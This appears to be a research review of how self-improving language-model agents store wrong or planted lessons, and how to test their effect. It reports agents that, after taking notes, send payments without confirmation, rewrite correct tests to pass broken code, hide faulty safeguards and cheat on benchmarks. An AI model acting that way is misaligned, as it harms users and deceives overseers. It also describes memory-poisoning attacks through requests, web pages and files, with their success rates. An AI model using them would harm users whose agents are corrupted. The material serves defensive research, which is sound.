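# Poisoned and Wrong Lessons in Self-Improving Language-Model Agents

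## How agents learn from their own lessons

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps. The model reads the instruction, calls a tool or runs some code, reads the result and chooses the next step. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change as it works, and the agent normally keeps nothing when the task ends. An agent that needed twenty steps to find out how a website's search box works will have to repeat them the next time it uses the site.

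Retraining could fix this, but it is expensive, and customers who can reach the model only through a company's interface often cannot do it. Since about 2023, researchers have tried the cheaper method of letting the agent take notes. After each task, the model writes a sentence or two about what worked or what went wrong, and the software saves the text and adds it to the model's prompt before later tasks. Each note is called a lesson, and the persistent memory that holds an agent's lessons and its records of past tasks is called the store.

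This works well enough that people keep building on it. One weakness is that a wrong lesson reaches the prompt the same way a right one does.

### One errand through the loop

AppWorld is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which an agent runs errands across nine simulated apps by writing short pieces of Python. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a learning system called ACE, whose prompts include a mundane worked example from AppWorld that contains every step of the loop.

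The user wants to know how much money has gone to roommates since 1 January, so the agent has to work out who the roommates are. It searches the descriptions of past payments on Venmo, the payment app, for words like "rent" and "utilities". It assumes everyone it finds this way is a roommate and adds up the payments, getting 79.0.

The next step is outcome feedback, which is any signal of how well a finished task went. Here a program compares the agent's answer with the correct one and reports that it failed because the expected answer was 1068.0. In a second call, the model reads the transcript and this report (and, in ACE's fullest setup, a reference solution) and looks for the cause of the failure. It finds that payment descriptions are a poor guide to who lives with whom, while the Phone app's contact list records relationships. In a third call, the model turns this diagnosis into a lesson,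 shortened here: to find out who the roommates are, look in the Phone app. The software numbers the lesson and adds it to the store. The model itself is unchanged, but the next time the user asks about roommates, the lesson is in the prompt before the agent's first step, so the agent can go straight to the contact list.

Suppose one word of the lesson is changed, so that it reads "to find out who the roommates are, look in the Venmo app." The line is as short and as confidently worded as the original, and it sounds sensible because roommates do pay each other through Venmo. If the user then asks the agent to split the cable bill, the agent reads the line, searches Venmo and sends payment requests to the people it finds there. They may include a colleague who once chipped in for lunch, and may not include the roommate who pays by bank transfer. The original mistake spoiled one task, but once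 stored as a lesson it can spoil every task that depends on knowing who the roommates are, for as long as the line stays.

The error can also come back a second way, because the model uses the transcript of the cable-bill task to write its next lesson. With good feedback, the model may notice the conflict and write a correction, but with little feedback it may write a more detailed lesson about which Venmo descriptions identify a roommate, leaving the error in the store twice.

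A wrong lesson is any lesson that makes the agent less successful or causes harm, whatever its origin. It is a planted lesson if an adversary caused the agent to store it.

### What the main systems store and serve

The idea goes back at least to Reflexion (2023), in which the model reflects in words on its failures so that it can plan better. ExpeL (2024) collected insights and scored each one by the model's own votes. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) criticize this whole family of systems for keeping a lesson because the model that wrote it believes it helps, or because it resembles the task at hand. Later systems have better bookkeeping, but the objection still applies to them.

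Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave the model one sheet of notes and let it rewrite the whole sheet. Write M for the current sheet and x for a new question. The model produces an answer y, and then the same model, under a different instruction, produces the next sheet M′:

y = Gen(x, M)

M′ = Cur(M, x, y)

The second line does not include the correct answer, so the curator, Cur, has to judge whether y was right before it decides what to keep. An error it misses can pass into M′ and from there into later answers. Another version also keeps past questions with the model's answers, fetches the three most similar to the new question, and revises the sheet before answering.

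With that version, GPT-4o went from 10% to 99% on the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24 from four given numbers. With nearly the same instructions and an empty sheet it solved 19%, so most of the gain came from the notes. Early in the run, the model had come up with a short program that tries every combination, which it saved and reused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and went from 12% to 14%. Smaller models gained little because they found so few correct solutions that flawed and half-finished strategies filled the sheet.

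Rewriting the whole sheet at once can erase most of its contents. On AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues found that a Dynamic Cheatsheet grew to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and then shrank to 122 in a single rewrite. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1, below the same model's 63.7 without any notes.

ACE avoids full rewrites. A model call named the Generator does the task. Another call, the Reflector, reads the transcript and feedback, extracts lessons, and tags the existing lessons that bore on the task as helpful, harmful or neutral. The Curator then drafts new entries, and ordinary code, with no language model involved, adds them to the list and merges near-duplicates. The result is a playbook, a single list of lessons included in the agent's prompt. One line from Pham and colleagues' runs of ACE has the counts "helpful=166 harmful=0" and the advice to take identifiers,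 such as an artist's number, from the output of earlier calls instead of assuming them. The Generator receives the advice without the counts.

Zhang and colleagues include a pruning step for playbooks that pass a set length. The version that Pham and colleagues ran never removes lessons, which protects good lessons from being lost in a sudden collapse but also preserves bad ones.

People accept this because the gains are large for a method that leaves the model's weights alone. With DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4, about level with the best production system on the public leaderboard in September 2025. Even without reference solutions, it reached 57.2. The average on two financial tasks rose from 69.1 to 81.9, and accuracy on a medical diagnosis test rose from 75.2 to 90.2. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, Ye,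 He and colleagues (2026) argue that growing lists like ACE's become bloated. They have one agent evolve the procedure another uses to build its notes as files and code, and report a mean relative gain of 16.9% over earlier methods.

All of these playbooks show the model the same list whatever the task. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows it only items from similar past tasks. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a body. The model writes at most three items per finished task, and the software simply adds them to the store. When a new task arrives, the software turns its text into a vector of numbers (an embedding), finds the past tasks with the closest vectors, and places their items in the system instruction, the part of the prompt that sets out how the model should behave. This step is called retrieval. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, ReasoningBank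 raised success by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points on three different models. Part of the benefit came from learning from failures. On the shopping tasks, one model scored 46.5 when it learned only from successes and 49.7 when it learned from both.

Retrieval changes which tasks a wrong lesson can affect. The bad line about roommates would probably stay out of the prompt when the user asks for a playlist, whereas an ACE playbook would include it there too. But retrieval by similarity adds the line to the prompt for the very tasks it can spoil.

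### When a store helps

Pham and colleagues write y(x, S) for the success score, between 0 and 1, of an attempt at task x with the set of lessons S in the prompt. The value of the set is the expected score over tasks and attempts:

V(S) = E[y(x, S)]

A store S helps only if V(S) > V(∅), where ∅ means no lessons. An agent that always runs with its playbook never observes V(∅), because it sees its successes and failures only with the lessons in place.

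Learning a playbook does not always improve an agent's performance. Pham and colleagues ran ACE with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and produced a playbook that raised success on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, from 74.9 to 97.5 out of 100. On AppWorld, the same model and procedure produced a playbook that lowered success from 78.4 without a playbook to 8.8 with it.

V can also be used to distinguish a bad store from a bad lesson. A lesson's marginal effect is the change in expected success that including it causes, all else equal, or V(S) with the lesson minus V(S) without it. Suppose twenty lessons raise success from 50 to 65, but success would be 70 without one of them. The store helps overall, even though that lesson has a marginal effect of −5. An operator who compares only the whole store with no store will keep all twenty lessons.

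The definition has two limits. V is an average over some population of tasks, so a lesson that is right for one user's errands can be wrong for another's. V also reflects only what the score measures, so y can still be 1 when the agent finishes the errand but leaks the user's address.

### Where outcome feedback comes from

Sometimes the environment supplies the result. Code that fails returns an error message. WebShop, a simulated store where the agent must find and buy a described product, returns a reward for the purchase, and ALFWorld indicates whether the agent reached the goal. This feedback is based on what happened, but it covers only what the designers chose to measure.

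In other settings, such as AppWorld, a program runs tests on the finished work. What the Reflector learns then depends heavily on how many of the results it sees. Every AppWorld task ends with a call named complete_task, and many tasks expect no answer in that call. In an experiment with no adversary, Pham and colleagues showed the Reflector only whether a task had passed. It wrote rules for a checker it had never seen, including a rule to always put a non-empty answer in that call. It later tagged that rule helpful 123 times and never harmful, though the group of lessons containing it lowered success more than any other group in the playbook. When the Reflector could see each failed test, it wrote no such rule.

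A person can also give feedback by correcting the agent or complaining, but none of these systems requires this. Where there is neither a test nor a reward, a model judges the outcome. In Ouyang and colleagues' system, the model that did the task also reads the transcript and labels it a success or a failure, without a reference answer. On WebArena's shopping tasks the label was correct 72.7% of the time, so for more than one task in four the model was explaining the wrong outcome.

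Judging errors did less damage than one would expect. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Success rates were similar for judges between 70% and 90% accurate, and highest at 100%. This is decent evidence that the system tolerates scattered mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it tolerates mistakes that are biased in one direction or caused deliberately.

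Zhang and colleagues found that notes sometimes lowered scores on financial tasks when the agent had no correct answers to learn from. ACE scored 67.3 and Dynamic Cheatsheet 68.3 on labeling items in financial documents while learning as they went, against 70.7 for the model with no notes. Zhang and colleagues attribute these losses to unreliable feedback, which lets misleading signals into the notes. On a companion task of financial calculation, ACE still gained 11 points without the answers.

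### A stored lesson outlives the session

The better-known attack on agents is prompt injection. Someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, the agent reads it during a task, and the model follows it as though it came from the user. In the basic case, the software discards the task's context when the task ends, so the hidden text can't affect the next task unless the agent reads it again. Harm done during the task may still be permanent, for example if the agent has sent money or deleted files.

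A stored lesson has no such limit. The software loads it again for each new task, or for each task similar to the one it came from, and the attacker doesn't need to be present.

Lessons also occupy a more trusted position than web pages. A careful system can mark a web page as outside material, but a lesson reaches the model as the agent's own experience. ReasoningBank places lessons in the system instruction. ACE's prompt instructs the model to read the playbook first and apply each relevant section, but to use its own judgement where the advice does not fit. A bad lesson can also be hard to detect from its wording. "Look in the Venmo app" is ordinary advice, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands would not flag it.

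If an agent reads an injected instruction hidden in a web page during a task, and the model then writes a lesson from the transcript, the lesson may repeat the instruction in the model's own words. The lesson stays in the store after the session ends, when the web page is no longer in the agent's context.

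## How wrong lessons get into memory

Three things have to happen before a planted lesson does any harm. The software has to write it to the store, retrieval has to bring it into a later prompt, and the model has to act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express this as a product, averaged over the documents, goals and later requests that an attack might meet:

success = E[I_write × I_retrieve × I_use]

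Each I is 1 if its step succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so the attack fails if any step fails. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack would succeed about half the time. Some published success rates cover only one of the steps.

### How much access an adversary needs

AgentPoison (2024) is the oldest attack discussed here and needs the most access. The attacker writes records directly into the store and designs them to be retrieved when a request contains a chosen phrase. *MIND* (2026), a paper on defending agents' memory, describes the requirement as limited write access to the store or to the documents the agent searches. Few outsiders have this access, and anyone who does can probably use it for more harmful attacks.

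Later attacks need less access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user who sends requests and reads the replies. In *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has only a web page that the agent might visit. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) used a documentation file that the agent opens. Pulipaka and colleagues planted text in documents, web pages and code repositories that a user asks an assistant to read. They call this sleeper memory poisoning because the planted item does nothing until it becomes relevant in a later conversation.

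*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Obsessive Experience Poisoning. The attacker is again an ordinary user, but submits worked cases instead of instructions, and the agent draws the wrong lesson from them itself. The attack needs no more access than MINJA. It comes last in the table because the attacker's material is the hardest to recognize.

| Attack | Access needed | Step attacked | Models tested | Measured success |
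|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Write access to the store or to searched documents | Retrieval, through a chosen phrase | GPT-4o, in a re-run by Wang and colleagues | 46% of math questions |
| MINJA, Dong and colleagues | An ordinary account, with one store for all users | Writing: the agent produces the bad record itself | Mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 57% to 99% of targeted requests, 76.8% on average |
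| Zombie Agents, Yang and colleagues | A web page the agent visits | Writing, and staying in the store | Gemini-2.5-Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | About 77% of later tasks with raw history stored, about 12% with written reflections |
| MemoryGraft, Srivastava and He | A file the agent reads and whose code it runs | Writing and retrieval | GPT-4o | Planted records were 47.9% of those retrieved |
| Sleeper memory poisoning, Pulipaka and colleagues | A document, page or repository the assistant reads | Writing and retrieval | Several, including GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All three steps worked in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of conversational behavior |
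| OEP, Wang and colleagues | An ordinary account, with one store for all users | Reflection, when the model turns cases into a lesson | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and four others | With GPT-4o, 59% of math questions, 52% of medical questions and 72% of tool tasks |

Ranking these percentages makes little sense because they measure different things. Dong and colleagues counted only requests that mentioned a patient, drug, product or term the attacker had picked in advance. Wang and colleagues counted every ordinary question in a test set, and considered the attack successful when the agent got wrong a question it would otherwise have got right.

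### Planting a record by asking questions

The MINJA attack works on agents that save each request with the reasoning used to answer it, and show the model the most similar past records as examples. Dong and colleagues attacked agents including EHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital records by writing and running code. The attacker chooses a patient and sends questions that lead the agent to look up a different patient instead. The agent saves its answers to these questions. When someone later asks for the first patient's prescriptions, the agent retrieves those records, the model copies their reasoning, and the reply lists the second patient's drugs.

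The attacker's requests produced the intended record 98.2% of the time. The attack's success rate on the later requests ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for a shopping agent running GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated requests fell by less than 2 points on average for the hospital and shopping agents, so an operator tracking overall success would have seen almost no change. It fell by 10 points for a general question-answering agent.

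The shopping agent stored only runs that the user judged to have gone well, but this is a weak safeguard because in an attack that user is the attacker.

Filtering incoming requests did not solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen them with an instruction written to catch this trick on hospital records. GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attack requests on one hospital database but none of 135 on the shopping agent. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 123 on the same hospital database but also flagged 34 of 50 innocent requests there.

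### Planting a record in something the agent reads

Yang and colleagues gave their web agents tasks that led to a poisoned page, then 20 unrelated tasks. They counted how often the agent carried out a planted command, such as sending private data to an outside address, during the unrelated tasks. The rate depended heavily on how the agent wrote its memory. When it stored its raw history, the planted text survived word for word and the attack worked about 77% of the time. With verbal reflection, in which the model writes a summary of what it learned, the rate fell to about 12%. With another method that refines experience before storing it, the rate was between 3% and 15%.

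For an agent that writes short lessons, the 12% figure is more relevant. Yang and colleagues argue that this is still no defense, and they are right that a single success can leak a customer's data. The drop may also be due more to this kind of planted text than to reflection. A long set of commands looks out of place in a summary of a shopping task, so the model often leaves it out. An attacker who knows that the agent summarizes can plant text that the model is more likely to keep.

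Sleeper memory poisoning plants something shorter, a false fact about the user. The fact might be that the user prefers a certain brand or wants every exported file sent to a certain address. It enters later prompts by the same route as a lesson drawn from a task. GPT-5.5 stored the planted item in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, with only 15 successful attempts among the 200 samples meant to change an agent's actions. Pulipaka and colleagues also give a headline range of 60% to 89%, which is hard to use because their abstract describes it as the share of retrieved memories that agents acted on, while their introduction describes it as the share of memories retrieved.

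In some assistants, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to save to memory. A check on the assistant's own replies therefore doesn't cover that selection.

Srivastava and He tested retrieval with a store of 110 records for MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, an agent that analyzes data. A hundred records gave sound advice, and ten planted records recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed. For twelve ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 were planted. Planted records therefore made up 9% of the store but almost half of what the model would read. One reason is that the agent searched both by matching words and by comparing embeddings, and kept whatever either search found, so a planted record had to turn up in only one of them.

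That experiment has two limitations. The 47.9% describes only what retrieval returned, and Srivastava and He did not measure how often the agent then took the shortcut. The attack also requires the agent to run code from the attacker's file, which builds the poisoned store, and an attacker who can get code to run has little need to poison memory. Wang and colleagues partly address the first limitation. They planted MemoryGraft's kind of record in a conversational agent's memory, and it made the agent fail on 52.6% of grade-school math questions.

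### How OEP turns a narrow truth into a general rule

All the attacks so far put something into the store that a careful reader could object to, such as a hidden command, a false fact or a bad procedure. OEP starts from cases that are supposed to be correct. Let t_e be an unusual task, m_e an unusual method and s_e the solution that the method gives for that task. Wang and colleagues require two things:

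O(t_e, s_e) = True

E[S(t, m_e)] < ε

O is an objective check of the solution, so the first line means that the method works on the unusual task. S(t, m_e) is 1 if the method succeeds on an ordinary task t and 0 if it fails, so the second line means that the method's average success on ordinary tasks is below some small number ε.

The cases alone do little damage, because one odd success supports many possible lessons and most of them are harmless. The attacker therefore adds a third element, a description of the disaster that follows if the agent does not use the method. In one of the paper's examples, the agent reads about trips that were booked without checking the weather forecast and ended with a hurricane and a blizzard. It writes a lesson to check the weather before making any booking. When a user then asks for a flight to an indoor business meeting, the agent looks up the forecast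 first. In a medical example, the agent learns to favor the diagnosis with the worst possible outcome. It then diagnoses dengue in a patient with chikungunya, even though the patient's joint pain pointed to chikungunya. The two diseases have similar symptoms, but chikungunya is rarely life-threatening.

The invented disasters account for most of the effect. With GPT-4o on math questions, the attack succeeded on 9% of questions when the attacker supplied only the problems, 15% when the attacker added solutions, and 59% when the attacker also added the disasters. Medical questions and tool tasks showed the same pattern.

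Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to a person who fears losses more than they value gains. The instruction they gave the model suggests a plainer explanation. It told the model to act as a safety analyst, read a set of incident records, and write down the most important principle for avoiding similar failures. Only that principle went into the store. When ten incident records all point to the same conclusion, an over-broad rule is a fairly reasonable answer, since the model wasn't asked when the principle applies. It would be worth testing an instruction that includes that question.

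Reflection accounts for only part of the attack's success. When the agent read the same cases without first summarizing them, the attack still succeeded on 47% of math questions. Having the agent write a lesson from them raised the success rate by another 12 percentage points.

The attack greatly reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks. GPT-4o with a self-updating memory built on LangChain, a common toolkit for agents, scored 92.9% on grade-school math when its experience was clean and 38.6% under attack. GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, fell from 98.9% to 28.6%. On medical questions, the same agent fell less, from 93.1% to 69.4%. The 72% success rate on tool tasks overstates the harm, because the attack counted as a success there if the agent made unnecessary calls. The LangChain agent went from about 1.2 steps per task to 2.8 but still got 87.7% of the tasks right.

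Wang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini failed on 31% of math questions, compared with 53% to 60% for four larger models. This evidence is suggestive, but it rests largely on one small model, and the GPT-5.4 result comes from a different agent.

### Why an audit of single entries misses it

Wang and colleagues compared OEP with three earlier attacks, MINJA, AgentPoison and MemoryGraft, on the same math agent, with and without a language model auditing requests and stored memories. Without the auditor, MINJA succeeded on 69% of questions and OEP on 59%. With the auditor, OEP still succeeded on 40%, while MINJA fell to 15% and AgentPoison and MemoryGraft to between 5% and 6%.

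The auditor had instructions to look for edge-case rules presented as general principles, and it removed some, but a single entry often doesn't contain the evidence needed to make that judgement. The weather advice is sensible for the ski trip in the case. It is a bad general rule because of all the bookings for which the weather doesn't matter, and the entry includes none of those. The rule has a negative marginal effect over the agent's usual tasks, but nobody can tell that from its text without knowing what those tasks are.

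Wang and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. They had a model judge whether each lesson was harmful, given a description of the tasks it would be used on. The model classed 77% of the math lessons as harmful over-generalizations, and three different models gave nearly the same figure. Wider evidence also helped before the lesson was written. When the agent looked for other cases before storing a lesson, the attack's success rate on math fell from 59% to 37%, and it fell to 29% when several agents debated the lesson first.

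An OEP attacker does tell the agent some false things. The hurricane, for example, never happened. Eight of the ten cases in each attack described a standard or inferior method leading to a bad outcome, and in one published medical case the "solution" is a misdiagnosis that the text then corrects. An auditor who asks only whether a case is plausible will tend to let it through, but would have good grounds to reject it after asking whether the agent actually did the task and what result the environment returned.

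### How the experiments differ from real use

Both MINJA and OEP assume that all of an agent's users share one memory store. A company might choose this so that everyone benefits from what the agent has learned. If each user has a separate store, an attacker has to get into the victim's account before their requests can reach the victim's store. Separate stores don't protect against a poisoned web page that the victim's own agent visits.

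The memory stores in the MINJA experiments also started nearly empty. EHRAgent began with four records and the other agents with none, and the attacker's 15 requests were mixed with 50 from ordinary users (or 10 with 30, for the question-answering agent). When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one hospital database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. They suggest this is because questions in that database are short and look alike whichever patient they concern, which makes it harder for the planted records to be the closest match. On the second hospital database, the success rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it barely changed.

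A hundred requests is very few for an agent in daily use, so the 76.8% average probably overstates MINJA's likely success against a busy hospital system. The shopping result is a good reason not to rely on high request volume alone as a defense.

The effect of OEP also depends on the other cases in the batch that the model reflects on. The attack had little effect when the attacker's cases were a small part of the batch, and it was strongest when they were the whole batch. If an agent reflects after every conversation, an attacker's conversation automatically makes up the whole batch, which doesn't happen if the agent mixes many users' tasks before writing a lesson.

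Yang and colleagues made sure that their agents encountered the poisoned page, whereas a real attacker can't be sure that an agent will find it. They gave the agent with a retrieval store of 3,000 entries 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to the page.

There is some evidence from outside the laboratory. Pulipaka and colleagues cite industry reports, including one by Microsoft's Defender security researchers, on malicious web pages and planted recommendations that corrupt assistants' memories in realistic settings. These reports support treating the route as real, but they don't establish how often such attacks happen. The success rates in the table don't either, because they cover only attempted attacks.

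### Wrong lessons with no adversary

An agent can also write wrong lessons without any attacker. As described earlier, a model acting as judge can mislabel the outcome of a task, and a model that sees only whether a task passed can invent a rule to explain the result. Even when the feedback is accurate and the lesson is right for the task that produced it, the agent can apply that lesson too widely.

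*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five Claude models and GPT-5.6 apply their memories too broadly. Each model first went through a harmless scripted interaction and wrote a note about it. The researchers then gave the model a task that the original instruction didn't cover, in a fresh session, and compared its behavior with and without the note. The right behavior on the new task never depended on the note, so any harmful change came from applying the note too broadly.

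In the first experiment, the user asked for a small chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother. The later tasks were simulated but serious, and their details included a reason to check with the user. In one, the agent was asked to apply a payment run that sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten attempts without memory, but applied the payment run in all ten when it had its own note about not asking for confirmation.

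Another experiment is closer to how a lesson-writing agent works. The agent repaired ten out-of-date software tests and kept a note of the procedure as it went. In all ten cases the code was right and the agent couldn't edit it, so changing the test was the correct repair. The researchers then gave it 50 cases in which the code was broken and the test was right. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the fault, but agents with notes often rewrote the test to accept the faulty result. One rewritten test accepted a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights.

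Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Model | Acts without asking, coding tasks: no memory, then with notes | Hides a broken safeguard: no memory, then with notes | Rise in cheating on ImpossibleBench with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6%, then 81.3% | 11.0%, then 78.0% | 4 points |
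| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.4%, then 49.4% | 12.0%, then 76.8% | 19 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5%, then 38.3% | 3.2%, then 82.3% | 16 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3%, then 15.2% | 5.0%, then 41.2% | 45 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4%, then 5.0% | 0.0%, then 5.3% | 1 point |

Newer models did better on some measures but not others. Opus 4.8 was far less likely than Sonnet 4.6 to skip a confirmation, yet its notes raised its cheating rate from 29% to 74%, the largest rise of any model. Fable 5 did well on every measure, but its safety filter ended 39% of the broken-safeguard sessions with notes, and those sessions count as harmless. The number of earlier repair sessions also had an uneven effect. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 hid more than half of the faults after a single repair session, whereas Opus 4.8 hid 41% after ten sessions and 18% after fifteen. Each of these figures comes from only six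 notes, so a few unusual notes could change it a lot.

Memory also distorted Opus 4.7's judgement. After a user described being hurt by feedback that missed errors, the model wrote notes that led it to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways the scope gets lost. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the original interaction justifies some behavior, and sc(m) the situations that the note's wording covers. If sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H), the agent made a mistake when writing the note. If the agent applies the note outside sc(m), it made a mistake when reading the note. An agent can make both mistakes in turn.

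A model judge rated 93.0% of 599 notes about skipping confirmation as broader than what the user had said, but fixing the wording would not be enough to prevent unsafe actions. Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in about a third of the high-stakes cases even when it had the raw transcript, which preserves the original context exactly. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its notes about confirmation, but its notes from the test repairs raised its rate of hiding broken safeguards from 36% to 96%.

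These results can't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The researchers scripted the first interactions, chose later tasks outside the original scope, and loaded the notes every time instead of only when retrieval selected them. Real users will often give an agent tasks that resemble the old ones, where the note is useful. Still, the experiments show that an agent can learn harmful lessons even if a defender blocks every malicious input. The notes on test repair came from ten correctly completed tasks, so a record of their origin would have shown nothing suspicious.

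## Testing what a planted lesson does

To find out whether a lesson does harm, a defender has to give it to an agent and measure what changes, because neither its wording nor the record of its origin reliably shows this. The safe way is to use an isolated copy of the agent with its own store and simulated email, payment and file systems. Nothing the copy writes should reach the store that serves real users.

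### Four versions of the store

The copy works through the same sequence of tasks with four different stores. Suppose the lesson under test is the one that tells the agent to find the user's roommates in the Venmo app. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| What the agent has to read | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| No store | 62% |
| Clean store | 70% |
| Clean store plus harmless filler as long as the planted lesson | 69% |
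| Clean store plus the planted lesson | 60% |

Adding the planted lesson to the clean store lowers success by 10 points, which is the lesson's marginal effect. The filler shows that 9 of those points come from the lesson's advice and 1 comes from adding an entry, whatever it says. Any extra text can distract the model, and if retrieval returns a fixed number of items, an extra item can push out a useful one.

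The first row helps an operator who has just found out that the store is poisoned decide whether to switch memory off. Here the poisoned agent does slightly worse than an agent with no memory, so switching memory off is a sensible first response. If the poisoned agent had scored 66%, switching memory off would lower its success rate, but could still be worth doing if the lesson makes the agent leak data or move money.

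The filler is a valid control only if it reaches the prompt as often as the planted lesson does. This happens automatically with a playbook, because the model sees all of it. Retrieval requires some care. In ReasoningBank, for example, a tester can attach the filler and the planted lesson to the same past task, so that both are equally likely to be retrieved.

The test is worth running twice, once with the store frozen, so that the agent reads lessons but writes none, and once with the agent writing as usual. The frozen run measures the effect of the planted lesson alone. In the second run, the agent may correct the error or copy it into new lessons, which is closer to real use but makes the results much noisier.

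### From storage to harm

A tester can measure the three steps of an attack (storing, retrieving and following the lesson) separately, and add a fourth, whether following it changes the result. Suppose the agent stores the lesson in 95% of trials. Where it is in the store, it reaches the prompt in 40% of later tasks, and where it is in the prompt, the agent follows it 70% of the time:

0.95 × 0.40 × 0.70 ≈ 0.27

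The agent therefore follows the lesson in about 27% of later tasks. If following it makes half of those tasks fail, and all of them would otherwise have succeeded, overall success falls by about 13 percentage points. A reader who saw only the 95% storage rate would expect a much larger drop. The rates can be multiplied only if each is measured among the cases that passed the previous stage.

To measure the stages, the tester searches the store after the planting session for the lesson or a paraphrase of it, and saves every later prompt. It is harder to judge whether the agent followed the lesson, because the agent may do the same thing without it. The tester therefore needs to choose a visible action in advance, such as searching Venmo for roommates, and count it in the filler runs too. For example, Pham and colleagues looked at AppWorld tasks that expect no answer. The agent gave one on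 69.0% of these tasks when the prompt included the rule about always giving an answer and others like it, and on 37.5% without them, so the rules account for about 31 percentage points.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports two of the stages separately for attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. In one type of attack, OpenClaw stored the planted instruction in 67.9% of cases and HERMES in 76.0%. In a later session, OpenClaw acted on only 13.8% of the instructions it had stored, while HERMES acted on 92.8%. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 9% for OpenClaw and 70% for HERMES. HERMES probably acted on more of its stored instructions because it loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it.

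Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the first of these numbers, the share of attacks that got into the store. Most people would take it to mean the share that made the agent do what the attacker wanted, so checking the definition helps when comparing papers.

### How many episodes a test needs

An agent's success rate varies by chance, so a small test can miss a real fall. Let p₁ be the success rate with the filler and p₂ the rate with the planted lesson. The usual approximation for the number of episodes (single attempts at a task) in each arm of the test is:

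n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a harmless lesson would look different from the filler in one test out of twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 70% to 60%:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

So the test needs about 350 episodes in each arm, or 1,400 for all four. Detecting a fall of 5 points from the same starting rate would take almost 1,400 in each arm. Changes in behavior often take fewer episodes to detect. If the planted lesson raises the rate of some visible action from 5% to 30%, about 35 episodes in each arm are enough. A tester who can run only a few episodes can therefore find out fairly quickly whether the agent follows a lesson, and then decide whether to run the larger test of how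 much success falls.

The formula assumes independent episodes, and agent tests often break that assumption. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that scores vary because tasks differ in difficulty and because the agent is inconsistent on the same task. Using the same tasks in every arm removes much of the variation due to task difficulty from the comparison. It doesn't widen the range of tasks tested, though, and 350 attempts at ten tasks reveal little about the lesson's effect on other tasks.

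### Why to repeat runs and shuffle tasks

Even without memory, the same agent gets different scores on the same benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software repairs. Depending on the setup, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a tester would need about nine runs in each arm to detect a 2-point difference.

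Memory tends to increase the variation between runs, because early luck affects which lessons the agent writes, and those lessons affect everything that follows. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two memory systems, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, three times each on website tasks. The spread between runs was larger with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, for example, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points with no memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but the direction is believable.

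If the agent writes lessons during the test, all the episodes in a run share one evolving store, so the sample size is the number of runs. Even 350 episodes from a single run are evidence about only one store. On WebArena's map tasks, ReasoningBank's scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point drop would take about ten runs in each arm.

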